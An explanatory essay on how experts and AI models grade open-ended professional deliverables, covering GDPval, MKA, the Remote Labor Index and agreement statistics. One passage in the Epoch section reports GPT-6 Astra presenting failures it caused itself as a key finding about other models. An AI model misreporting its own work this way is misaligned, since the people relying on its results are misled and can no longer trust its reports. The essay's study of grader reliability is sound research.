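# Grading open-ended professional work with human experts and AI models, and the risks of AI grading AI

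## What it means to grade work that has no single right answer

Much professional work ends in a deliverable, such as a report, spreadsheet, slide deck or piece of code, that someone else will use. Its quality is a matter of judgement, and for most of history the judge was a competent person from the same trade. AI developers now also use AI models to grade such work, both to measure how well other models do professional tasks and to train them to do those tasks better. Whether these grades deserve trust depends first on what such a grade is.

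A typical case comes from GDPval, a collection of 1,320 tasks that OpenAI gathered from professionals in 44 occupations. In one of its 220 public tasks, the worker acts as a US federal grant manager and must create a "Federal Applicant Risk Assessment Tool", a document that reviewers can use to assess grant applicants. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examines this task in detail. The prompt comes with no reference documents and names one outside source, the federal grant rules known as the Uniform Guidance. The tool must work for every type of applicant.

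Suppose two experienced compliance officers do the task. One opens with the applicant's audit history and gives it the most space, because past conduct is good evidence of future conduct. The other starts with accounting systems and staffing, because a first-time applicant has no history to check. Both tools are usable, and a manager could reasonably want either, but a grader who used the first as an answer key would fail the second.

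Law examiners have long graded work that has no single right answer. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade written legal answers, defines an open-text answer partly by the fact that "no answer key can list every acceptable text". German examination law forbids examiners to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. Measuring an answer's similarity to a good one does not help much either. In one study of legal summaries that Nagl cites, experts' scores correlated at only 0.13 to 0.21 with ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference text.

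Someone has to judge such work, and there are two common ways to do it. In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees the request and two deliverables, and says which is better or that they tie. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals compare unlabelled AI and human deliverables this way. The headline result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader prefers the model's deliverable to the human one (some reports add the ties). Graders considered structure, style, format and appearance as well as correctness, and nobody told them in advance how much each should count.

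Work with no single right answer can instead be graded with a rubric, a written list of criteria that the grader marks as each met or not met. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks, uses rubrics that average 71 criteria per task, each weighted from 1 to 5. The score is the share of the total weight that the deliverable earns. A deliverable that meets criteria of weight 5 and 3 but misses one of weight 2 scores 8 out of 10, or 80%.

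Both formats can apply to the same work. GDPval's public tasks also have rubrics, and *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) reports rubric scores on 201 of them instead of the share of wins and ties. These percentages are not interchangeable, because a deliverable can earn 80% of a rubric's points and still lose to the human version every time. One reason is that a rubric can omit or misstate a requirement. The grant task's 54-point rubric covers presentation, length, topics and citations, but Hua and colleagues found no check that the tool works for all applicant types. The rubric also requires a yes/no question on every topic, although the prompt makes an exception for conflicts of interest. An expert comparing two whole deliverables can notice either point. But a preference alone doesn't explain why a deliverable lost or show whether the winner was good.

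Either format can use an expert grader, who is a person with professional experience in the occupation, or a model grader, which is an AI model that reads the deliverable and gives the same kind of verdict.

### Reliability and validity

A grade is reliable if another grader, or the same grader on another day, would give the same deliverable a similar grade. It is valid for a given use if there is good reason to interpret it the way people do in that use. Clients will assume that a deliverable with a high grade does what they need, so a valid grade here must reflect how well the deliverable meets that need.

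Grading can easily be reliable without measuring whether the work is good. Hua and colleagues examined a software task from APEX-SWE, a benchmark by the company Mercor, in which the worker must write a script that uploads a particular file of user records to cloud storage. Six automatic tests check that the script runs and that a correctly formatted, non-empty file arrives in the right place. The researchers ran the official solution and three sabotaged versions: one uploaded five dummy users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled every email address. All four passed all six tests. The tests should give the same verdict every time, but they passed scrambled addresses that would be useless to a client. Adding one line to compare the uploaded rows with the original file caught all three sabotaged versions. Of the 25 public tasks of this type, 13 had tests that would let altered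 content through.

Model graders show the same split as automatic tests, which are an extreme case because they involve no judgement. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models, the newest from the Claude 4.6 generation, score 977 Brazilian student essays several times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Individual models largely repeated their own scores, and all of them correlated about equally well with the human scores. Yet the harshest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays. Averaging several scores from one model therefore makes the result steadier but does not correct that model's harshness or leniency.

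A uniformly harsh grader does no damage when grades are used only for ranking, but its harshness matters a great deal when there is a pass mark. Nagl describes a Polish study based on the exam for the country's public-procurement appeals board. A model grader, given the examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, scored three AI-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental legal errors.

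Reliability statistics can also mislead here, because they can reflect the set of answers at least as much as the grader. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built short science answers for which the right verdict on every checklist item was known, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade them. The model got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong, and nearly all its mistakes were false passes (accepting what it should reject). Zhu then computed KR-20, a coefficient from educational testing that describes how consistently the items on a test separate strong answers from weak ones. It was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free ones. In simulations with the error rate held fixed, changing only how much the answers varied in completeness moved the coefficient from about 0.01 to 0.68.

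Zhu proposes finding a grader's error rate by comparing its verdicts with known correct ones. Professional work has no known correct verdicts, so agreement with experts, the nearest substitute, has become the usual yardstick for model graders. But experts can disagree widely. In a German study that Nagl reports, 15 or 16 correctors each graded the same 15 mock law exams with a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale that ends at 18. Some of that gap presumably comes from carelessness or temperament, but some may reflect legitimate differences of opinion about what good legal work looks like, and measuring agreement cannot separate the two.

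### Measuring agreement

Patwardhan and colleagues turn each pairwise verdict into a number: 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human one, and 0.5 for a tie. If $H$ is an expert's verdict and $M$ the model grader's, their agreement rate is

$$A = \text{average of } \left(1 - |H - M|\right).$$

Identical verdicts count 1, opposite verdicts count 0, and a tie against a clear preference counts one half. Four invented comparisons show the arithmetic:

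| Comparison | Expert | Model grader | 1 − difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal memo | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Budget spreadsheet | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slide deck | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Care plan | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 2.5 over four comparisons, so the agreement rate is 62.5%. The same formula measures how well experts agree among themselves. When several experts have judged one deliverable, the calculation covers every pair of them, averaging first within the deliverable and then across deliverables. If three experts vote 1, 1 and 0, one of the three pairs matches, so a two-to-one majority yields an agreement of only 33%. For pass/fail verdicts on a rubric, where the only values are 0 and 1, the formula reduces to the share of grader pairs who gave the same verdict, which is how Singh and colleagues use it.

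The baseline for agreement with experts is 50%, not zero. A grader that flips a coin between "model" and "human" will agree with the experts half the time if there are no ties, and a grader that calls everything a tie can never score below 50%. In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues reported 66% agreement between their model grader and experts, and 71% between experts, which are 16 and 21 points above that baseline.

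Cohen's kappa corrects for luck explicitly. If $p_o$ is the share of verdicts on which two graders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by guessing, each at their own usual rates, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two graders each pass 90 of 100 rubric criteria and give the same verdict on 90. By chance, both would pass a criterion 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.82 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. If each grader instead passed 50 of the 100 and they still agreed on 90, $p_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa 0.8. Raw agreement is 90% in both cases, but kappa is lower in the first because two graders who pass nearly everything would agree on most criteria by chance.

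Published agreement figures need the same care. In the APEX-SWE audit, two authors independently classified the 25 tasks into three levels and agreed on 21 (84%), with a kappa of 0.73. Singh and colleagues report 96.2% agreement between their model grader and experts on rubric criteria, with a kappa of 0.91. They had removed some redundant passing criteria from high-scoring tasks to balance passes and fails, which guards against the inflation in the example above.

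Basic kappa treats every mismatch as equally bad, so a tie against a win counts as much as a loss against a win. Patwardhan and colleagues say they didn't use it because their three verdicts are ordered. That reason is only partly convincing, since weighted versions of kappa give partial credit for near misses and still correct for chance. A plain agreement rate and a kappa are different quantities, so one study's 66% can't be compared directly with another's 0.73.

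### From verdicts to a ranking

If every AI model's deliverables face the same human deliverables, the win rate is enough to put the models in order. Often there is no common opponent, and graders compare AI models with each other in whatever pairs come up. The usual tool for turning such verdicts into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

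$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

In practice, evaluators start with the verdicts and work out the strengths. Suppose graders prefer system A to system B in 20 of 30 comparisons, prefer B to C in 20 of 30, and never compare A with C. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so C's strength can be set to 1. B beat C twice as often as it lost, so B's strength is 2, and A did equally well against B, so A's strength is 4. The model then predicts that A would beat C in 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, of comparisons. Real verdicts rarely fit any set of strengths exactly, so a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Leaderboards often convert the strengths to the Elo scale from chess, on which a ratio of 2 to 1 is a gap of about 120 points.

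The basic formula doesn't account for ties; one common workaround counts each as half a win for both sides. It also assumes that a single number can describe each competitor. A system that writes excellent memos but broken spreadsheets gets one strength in between, and its rank then depends on how many of the tasks were spreadsheets. Collecting more verdicts narrows the error bars but doesn't correct a preference that all the graders share. If every grader favors long documents, systems that write longer ones will rank higher.

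### Why models began to grade

Expert judgement is slow. Experts took 109 minutes on average to grade a GDPval task for the first time. Patwardhan and colleagues value that time at $86 at median wages, about a quarter of the cost of having a professional do the task. They collected three deliverables per task from each AI model and had three experts grade each one, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model over 220 tasks. At more than an hour each, those comparisons take about a working year of professional time per model, and new models arrive every few months.

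With a rubric, some of the work of grading happens before there is anything to grade. For each MKA task, an expert spent three to eight hours assembling the files, solving the task and writing the rubric. A grader must then check every deliverable against dozens of criteria. Singh and colleagues asked experts to do this for only 50 deliverables, and used a model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, to produce the published scores.

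Training makes the shortage far worse. A model trained by trial and error makes many attempts at each task, and every attempt needs a grade. A modest hypothetical run with 1,000 rounds, 100 tasks a round and 8 attempts per task would need 800,000 grades. At an hour each, they would take one person nearly 400 working years. A model grader can supply them. Sunkavalli, working alone, collected more than 100,000 essay gradings for a single paper.

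OpenAI offered its model grader as an experiment in 2025, and *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes it as less reliable than the experts and not a replacement for them. The MKA scores, published in November 2026, come from a model grader that its developers had checked against experts on a sample. Whether such a check is enough depends on what the grades are for.

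| Kind of evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Blind expert comparison | Which deliverable would a professional prefer, without knowing who made it? |
| Expert grading against a written standard | Does the deliverable meet requirements that somebody set down in advance? |
| Agreement studies | How often does a model grader match experts, and how often do experts match each other? |
| Controlled bias experiments | Does a model grader favour its own or its family's work when quality is equal? |
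| Mathematical analysis | How much can an imperfect grader reveal about the systems it grades, even in the best case? |
| Training experiments | What happens to an AI system that learns from model grades, or survives selection by them? |
| Observation of deployed use | Where do model grades already decide something, and who checks them? |

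## Experts comparing whole deliverables blind

To build GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each. They then recruited people with at least four years of experience in those occupations, who also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. The experts they accepted had 14 years of experience on average. These experts wrote tasks based on their own past work, and at least three reviewers checked each task.

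In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must write a procedure for booking members into on-site accommodation. The request comes with a document of rough steps and another of screenshots, and the result should be a branded PDF that the other concierges can follow. Tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

Experts from the same occupation as the task grade the unlabelled deliverables and write down their reasons for each verdict. Having each AI model attempt every task three times is useful because a model can produce a sound spreadsheet on one attempt and a broken one on the next.

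The blinding is imperfect. The researchers removed model names from filenames but left style and content alone, because altering those would have changed the work being graded. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally identified itself by name. An expert who recognises an AI author might mark the work down for that reason or grade it more leniently, and either would bias the win rate. Asking graders to guess the author after each verdict would at least show how often they can tell.

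### The reasons experts gave

Patwardhan and colleagues used an AI model to sort the experts' written justifications into types of failure. Adding up the subtypes in the version of the paper for the ICLR 2026 conference gives these shares of all samples:

| Failure | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
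| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Many of the instruction failures were basic. Gemini left out a requested deliverable in 7.8% of samples, and Grok delivered the wrong format in 4.9%. Factual errors look rare by comparison, but that may be partly because they are harder to notice than a missing file. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet might take an hour to find.

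These reasons are weaker evidence than the verdicts. Claude lost about 52% of its comparisons, but the labels cover at most 15% of its samples, so most of its losses apparently came from something vaguer than a specific defect. The sorting also seems unstable. In the October 2025 version of the paper, the team reported that GPT-5 had the fewest instruction failures and lost mainly on formatting. In the conference version's table, Claude has the fewest instruction failures, and GPT-5 has more instruction failures than formatting failures.

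Appearance does affect the result, though. The team wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. This eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt also asked for checks of correctness, so better formatting may not account for the whole increase.

### What 71% agreement means

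Very different situations could produce the 70.8% agreement between GDPval's experts (ignoring ties, to keep the arithmetic simple).

Two experts comparing the same pairs of deliverables could agree about 70% of the time for different reasons. Suppose one deliverable in every pair is better, and each expert identifies it 82% of the time but errs on the rest through haste or fatigue. Two such experts would agree on 0.82² + 0.18², or about 70%, of pairs. The rate would be the same if nobody made mistakes but 18% of the profession held a different standard and always preferred the other deliverable. It would also be similar if the better deliverable were obvious in 42% of pairs, and in the other 58% the two were equally good and experts chose at random. Agreement would then be 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5, or 71%.

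Having three graders per deliverable doesn't help to tell these situations apart, because the three would be unanimous about 56% of the time in each. But the remedies differ. If experts are careless, adding graders will bring the majority closer to the truth. If they hold different standards, adding graders will only show which standard is more common. If the deliverables are equally good, an even split is correct and needs no remedy. Giving experts the same pair again some weeks later would help to distinguish carelessness from settled differences of opinion.

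Some evidence suggests that close calls account for part of the disagreement. Experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose deliverables were easiest to tell from a professional's. When other experts re-examined GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5's version. If close calls are the main cause, agreement should drop as models approach professional quality, even if experts grade just as well. The 70.8% agreement rate comes from 2025 models and may well be too high for current ones.

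### Win rates since 2025

The best system in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5% and GPT-5 had 39.0%, where the paper's definition of win rate excludes ties. Experts graded all of these comparisons. These results are now dated, and it is less clear who graded later ones.

By February 2026 the top GDPval score was 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, break that down into 60% wins and 14% ties. They describe the graders as experts but note that OpenAI had not stated how many judged each deliverable in the later rounds. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported wins or ties of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI did not say there whether experts or a model had graded the work. These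 appear to be the latest official results. OpenAI's September launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, left GDPval out of its table of professional benchmarks.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis produces a separate set of scores called GDPval-AA. In the original version, the model Gemini 3 Pro compares AI deliverables with one another on the public tasks. No human deliverables are included, so the resulting Elo scores can rank AI systems but can't show how any of them compares with a professional. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a mid-2026 score of 1861 for Claude Opus 5 from the second version, which also uses a model as the grader.

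| Published | Top system | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% wins or ties | Experts, three per deliverable |
| By February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% wins or ties | Experts, number not stated |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% wins or ties | Not stated |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 1861 Elo (GDPval-AA v2) | A model |

The rise from 47.6% to 84.9% is too large to attribute to small changes in the test, but the two figures are not perfectly comparable. Besides the question of who graded, Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has now passed. One asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier to write once the half-year is over. Published scores also differ in whether they include ties. The research group Epoch AI charts only wins by default, while OpenAI's April post counts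 ties as well. Including ties raises GPT-5.2 Pro's score from 60% to 74%.

### Whether a client would accept the work

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval but 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, another test in which people judge finished work. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the index from freelance projects. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe 240 projects, most of which they bought as past work samples from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. The projects include product animations, architectural drawings, music arrangements and data analyses. The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on each project (the median was 11.5), and the average price was about $630.

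Each project has a client's brief, input files and the professional's deliverable. Evaluators see all of these beside the AI's deliverable and know which is which, so the comparison isn't blind. They choose one of three verdicts: the AI's work falls short of the brief or of professional quality, so a reasonable client would reject it; it satisfies the brief as well as the human's work does, so the client would accept it; or it meets that standard and is also better overall. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which at least two of the three evaluators choose either of the last two verdicts.

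Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement between evaluators, compared with GDPval's 70.8%, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because nearly every deliverable failed. In 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, passed only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree about 95% of the time by chance. Individual evaluators may have passed more than the majority did, which would lower that baseline. Still, the 94.4% is very weak evidence that evaluators agreed on the few deliverables that deserved a pass. The researchers audited every AI deliverable marked as successful, which guards against undeserved passes but leaves undeserved fails in the score.

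A second exercise allows a better comparison. Evaluators judged two AI deliverables against each other and could call them equal. They gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time and opposite verdicts 5.9% of the time. If both figures refer to pairs of evaluators, giving half credit for the remaining 37.2%, as GDPval's measure does, yields about 75%. So the two groups of graders look similarly consistent when the outcome is in doubt.

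Scores have risen since 2025. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores from human graders of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Center also tried a model grader, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, lists the same human-graded results without confidence intervals. If the projects are treated as a random sample, Fable 5's score has a margin of error of nearly 5 points in either direction. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 amounts to only five projects.

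Part of the increase comes from giving the agents more time, software and feedback. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. The 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work before submission.

The same model can get 84.9% on one test and 6.3% on the other because "preferred to the human's work" and "acceptable to a client" are different standards, and either can be harder to meet. A deliverable can beat a poor human version when the client would have rejected both, or lose to an excellent one and still be perfectly usable.

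The second case was common on GDPval. Experts who re-examined GPT-5's losses rated about 29% of the losing deliverables as bad or catastrophic. They rated roughly half as "acceptable but subpar", meaning that a client could use them but the human's were stronger. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. Assuming that all the winners were usable, roughly 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use and 82% were usable.

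Asking about acceptability would therefore have raised GPT-5's score on GDPval's tasks, so the switch to a client's standard can't by itself explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. The work itself must be much of the reason. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index leans towards visual and audio projects that take people four times as long. In the 2025 runs, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of AI deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One video lasted 8 seconds instead of the 8 minutes the client had asked for.

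The pass mark is also stricter than "a client would accept it" suggests, because the AI's work must meet the brief at least as well as the professional's does. Work that a client would accept but that meets the brief slightly less well has no clear place on the scale. Knowing which deliverable is the AI's may also make evaluators harsher, though nobody can tell how much without a blind version of the test.

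### Rare errors, missing context and hidden flaws

A win rate counts every loss equally, whether the deliverable was slightly dull or would have hurt someone. Experts called about 3% of GPT-5's losses catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and recommendations of fraud. Those losses made up at most 1.8% of all its deliverables.

Even errors that rare can outweigh the benefits. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the saving when a professional tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. On their figures, this saves about $55 on a task that would otherwise cost $361, but they note that the estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Those mistakes would cancel the saving at an average cost of about $3,000 each if reviewers missed all of them, or $30,000 each if reviewers missed one in ten, and a wrong diagnosis can cost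 more than that. Human professionals also make serious mistakes, so deciding whether AI adds risk would require rating their deliverables in the same way.

The sample is too small to measure the rate of even rarer errors. Three attempts at each of 220 tasks make 660 deliverables per model. Even if experts found no catastrophic errors in them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 220.

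Both tests also leave out work that depends on conversation or on knowing the organisation. GDPval excludes tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people, and its requests include the full context. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, team projects and anything else that requires talking to the client. When the GDPval team cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores on such benchmarks would suggest that people will delegate more tasks to AI, but would not imply that AI could take over whole jobs.

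The last limitation is the grader's time. GDPval's experts spent 109 minutes on a first grading, but Remote Labor Index evaluators spent 11.4 minutes on projects that had taken professionals 28.9 hours. Eleven minutes is enough to notice a missing file or an ugly logo, but probably not to trace every formula in a financial model. Brand and Burnham also point out that little is known about what stops graders from judging on superficial qualities.

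Graders can miss flaws if they look at a deliverable only quickly. In one bathroom redesign, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of the room, and GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture should have been rendered from was crude and misshapen, which a grader would discover only by opening the 3D file. Adding graders doesn't help if they all look only at the picture. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement among graders to fall as AI deliverables become more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

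## Experts grading against a written standard

A grader using a rubric has to check each requirement in turn, not just take a quick look. Someone must first decide what those requirements are, and MKA, the Google DeepMind benchmark, shows how much work that takes. Its 200 tasks cover 83 occupations, from radiologists to land surveyors, and each comes with 2 to 45 input files. In one of ten extra tasks published as samples, a workforce planning analyst must read two charts of flows between 15 departments, combine them with headcount records and staffing rules, and produce a branded workbook that ranks which departments feed most and least into each of the others. The rubric for that workbook has 90 criteria.

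### How experts write a rubric

An expert with at least five years of experience in the job writes each MKA task. The expert solves the task, produces a reference deliverable, and then breaks the result down into pass/fail criteria. Each criterion specifies a value, tolerance or property that a grader should find. For the workforce task, one criterion might name the department that belongs at the top of a particular list, and another might require the company logo. A grader can check either without redoing the analysis.

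For nearly all of the 14,284 criteria, the author also wrote a justification that identifies the source of the answer in the input files and explains any calculation needed. A second expert in the same job then reviewed the task. The justifications make that review much easier because the reviewer can trace the author's reasoning to a particular page or cell.

Only 4.7% of criteria have the top weight of 5. The average weight is about 2.6, so in a typical task with 71 criteria, a criterion of weight 5 is worth less than 3% of the total. A financial model could get its most important figure wrong and still score 97%, as long as the mistake affected no other criteria.

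The people who wrote the criteria marked 29.5% of them as depending on others, so an AI system that misreads a chart may lose points for the misreading and again for every total calculated from it. Singh and colleagues recorded these dependencies but did not use them in the score. How many points a mistake loses therefore depends partly on how many criteria the writer happened to divide its consequences into.

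### Why experts agree on 99.8% of criteria

Singh and colleagues tested how consistently people apply these rubrics, using one AI deliverable for each of 50 tasks. Three experts in the field, who did not know which model had produced the deliverable, independently marked each criterion as passed or failed and wrote down their reasons. Any two of them gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. GDPval's experts, who compared whole deliverables, agreed 70.8% of the time.

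Luck does not explain the high agreement, because guessing would give only about 57%. Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two graders, was 0.996.

The better explanation, which Singh and colleagues give, is that the criteria are factual checks. The rubric's author had already settled the arguable questions, such as which figures matter and how close an answer must be, so the graders only had to check whether the deliverable matched. The two compliance officers who built different grant tools would presumably agree on whether a tool has a section on audit history, but they would disagree about whether that section should come first. A rubric author has to settle that question before grading starts.

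Agreement of 99.8% is very high, even for factual checks. People who work through dozens of items usually make slips, yet these experts split on only about three criteria in a thousand, so it would be good for another team to repeat the study. The study also covered only criteria weighted 3 to 5, about half of the total. Agreement on minor formatting points could be lower.

### Lawyers using rubrics and comparisons

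Graders can apply a rubric identically and still fail to pick out the better work. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *JudgmentBench* by having 51 practising lawyers grade legal work with rubrics and with pairwise comparisons. The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection that the legal AI company Harvey compiled in 2024. They include drafting a more client-friendly indemnification clause and writing questions for potential jurors. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with points for substance, structure and style and deductions for faults such as invented facts.

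Testing the two methods fairly requires knowing which work is better without relying on either method, so Yang and colleagues created the differences in quality themselves. They had Claude Opus 4.6 do every task at three levels by asking for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. For any given task, a lawyer either scored one output from each level with the rubric or compared the three outputs in pairs. About 17 lawyers used each method on each task.

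| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Share of pairs in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 when a method puts the three levels in the intended order and −1 when it reverses them. Random orders average 0. The researchers pooled all the lawyers' verdicts on a task before calculating the correlation, which magnifies small differences in individual accuracy. If 17 lawyers each have a 66.9% chance of ordering a pair as intended, their majority will do so about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each has a 54.2% chance. The gap between 0.150 and 0.908 therefore applies to a panel of lawyers, and someone who can afford only one lawyer per deliverable would gain much less from switching to comparisons.

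Comparing two deliverables took about 40% as long as scoring one against a rubric, not counting the time spent writing the rubrics. The saving shrinks when there are many deliverables to compare. Ten deliverables need ten rubric scores but make 45 possible pairs. At these speeds, scoring all ten would take 47 minutes and comparing every pair would take 86, although evaluators can usually work out a ranking from a fraction of the pairs.

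The weak point of the experiment is the intended order, because a model asked for excellent work may not produce anything better than good work. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience thought the differences resembled those among junior lawyers' drafts. But when the team asked GPT-5.4 to pick the better output, it chose "excellent" over "good" in only 69 of 100 pairs, and "good" over "intermediate" in 67. The researchers had deliberately chosen subtle differences so that the comparisons wouldn't be trivial. Some of the rubrics' apparent mistakes may therefore be cases where the "excellent" output was no better.

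The rubrics were also at a disadvantage, because the experts who wrote them had no reason to target the six qualities that the prompts varied. The outputs all came from one model working from the same documents, so they probably made many of the same legal points. When the researchers compared outputs from different levels criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. In most of the rest, the higher-level output earned more points. Rubrics written to capture depth and nuance might do considerably better.

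Length is a more serious problem. The higher-level outputs tended to be longer, so a lawyer who just picked the longer document would often match the intended order, and quickly. Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the weaker output in 300 pairs to reverse which was longer, and asked returning lawyers to judge the new pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the preference advantage above chance is associated with length. If that share applies to the overall result, fewer than 6 of the 16.9 percentage points by which comparisons beat chance would remain. Rubrics beat chance by 4.2 points, some of which may also be due to length.

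That estimate assumes that being longer helps an excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it. Length can also be a sign of real quality in legal work, because dealing with an exception takes space. All eight AI models the team tried as graders also put more pairs in the intended order when they compared outputs than when they scored them, but a shared preference for long documents could also explain that. The experiment is good evidence that these rubrics missed differences that lawyers noticed, but weaker evidence that those differences were in legal quality.

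### Whether rubrics are more objective

Rubrics are often considered more objective than preferences. The MKA result supports this if "objective" means that different graders apply the standard in the same way, at least for criteria that state the expected answer. It does not show that another expert would have written the same standard. Graders could also agree and still be wrong, for example by all applying the grant task's mistaken criterion on conflicts of interest.

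Weights also leave a lot of room for opinion. Suppose one market report has a correct forecast but lacks a summary and chart labels, while another has both but gets the forecast wrong. If the forecast is worth 5 points and the other two items are worth 3 each, the second report wins by 6 points to 5. Lowering those two items to 2 points each puts the first report ahead by 5 to 4. A reasonable expert could choose either set of weights, perhaps depending on whether the client plans to present the report or trade on it.

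A direct test would be to have two experts independently write rubrics for the same task, grade the same deliverables with both, and see whether the rankings match. MKA's second reviewer is a weaker check, because a reviewer can easily approve criteria they wouldn't have thought to write and miss ones that were left out.

Rubrics at least give a client specific criteria and weights to dispute. Yang and colleagues suggest that graders use the rubric as a guide while comparing whole deliverables.

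### Why 65% of a rubric can still mean rejection

Epoch AI has been grading AI systems on its own staff's work. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the basic idea of picking tasks people regularly do in their jobs and repeatedly checking how well AI does them. In that first attempt, the researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and the AI systems failed every task.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an expanded version called the Epoch Automation Reports. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-center research and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It got one attempt, with no human help.

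The graders used the standard Epoch applies to its employees, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a second round in November, again graded by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of AI benchmarks. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on the task of analysing a data center.

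Hong and colleagues say that every October deliverable would have been rejected or sent back if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% does not mean that only a third of the work remains. One reason is that the models may be passing the easier items. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A deliverable like that could earn points for a clear question and a tidy write-up even though its main conclusion was false.

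Other failures were matters of taste. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 produced a chart with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. It is hard to write a rubric in advance that penalizes this crowding, because any single label might be useful.

The MKA scores, which come from a model grader, show how much a percentage depends on the share of easy criteria. Singh and colleagues separated out the criteria that four older models all routinely passed, which make up about 45% of the total.

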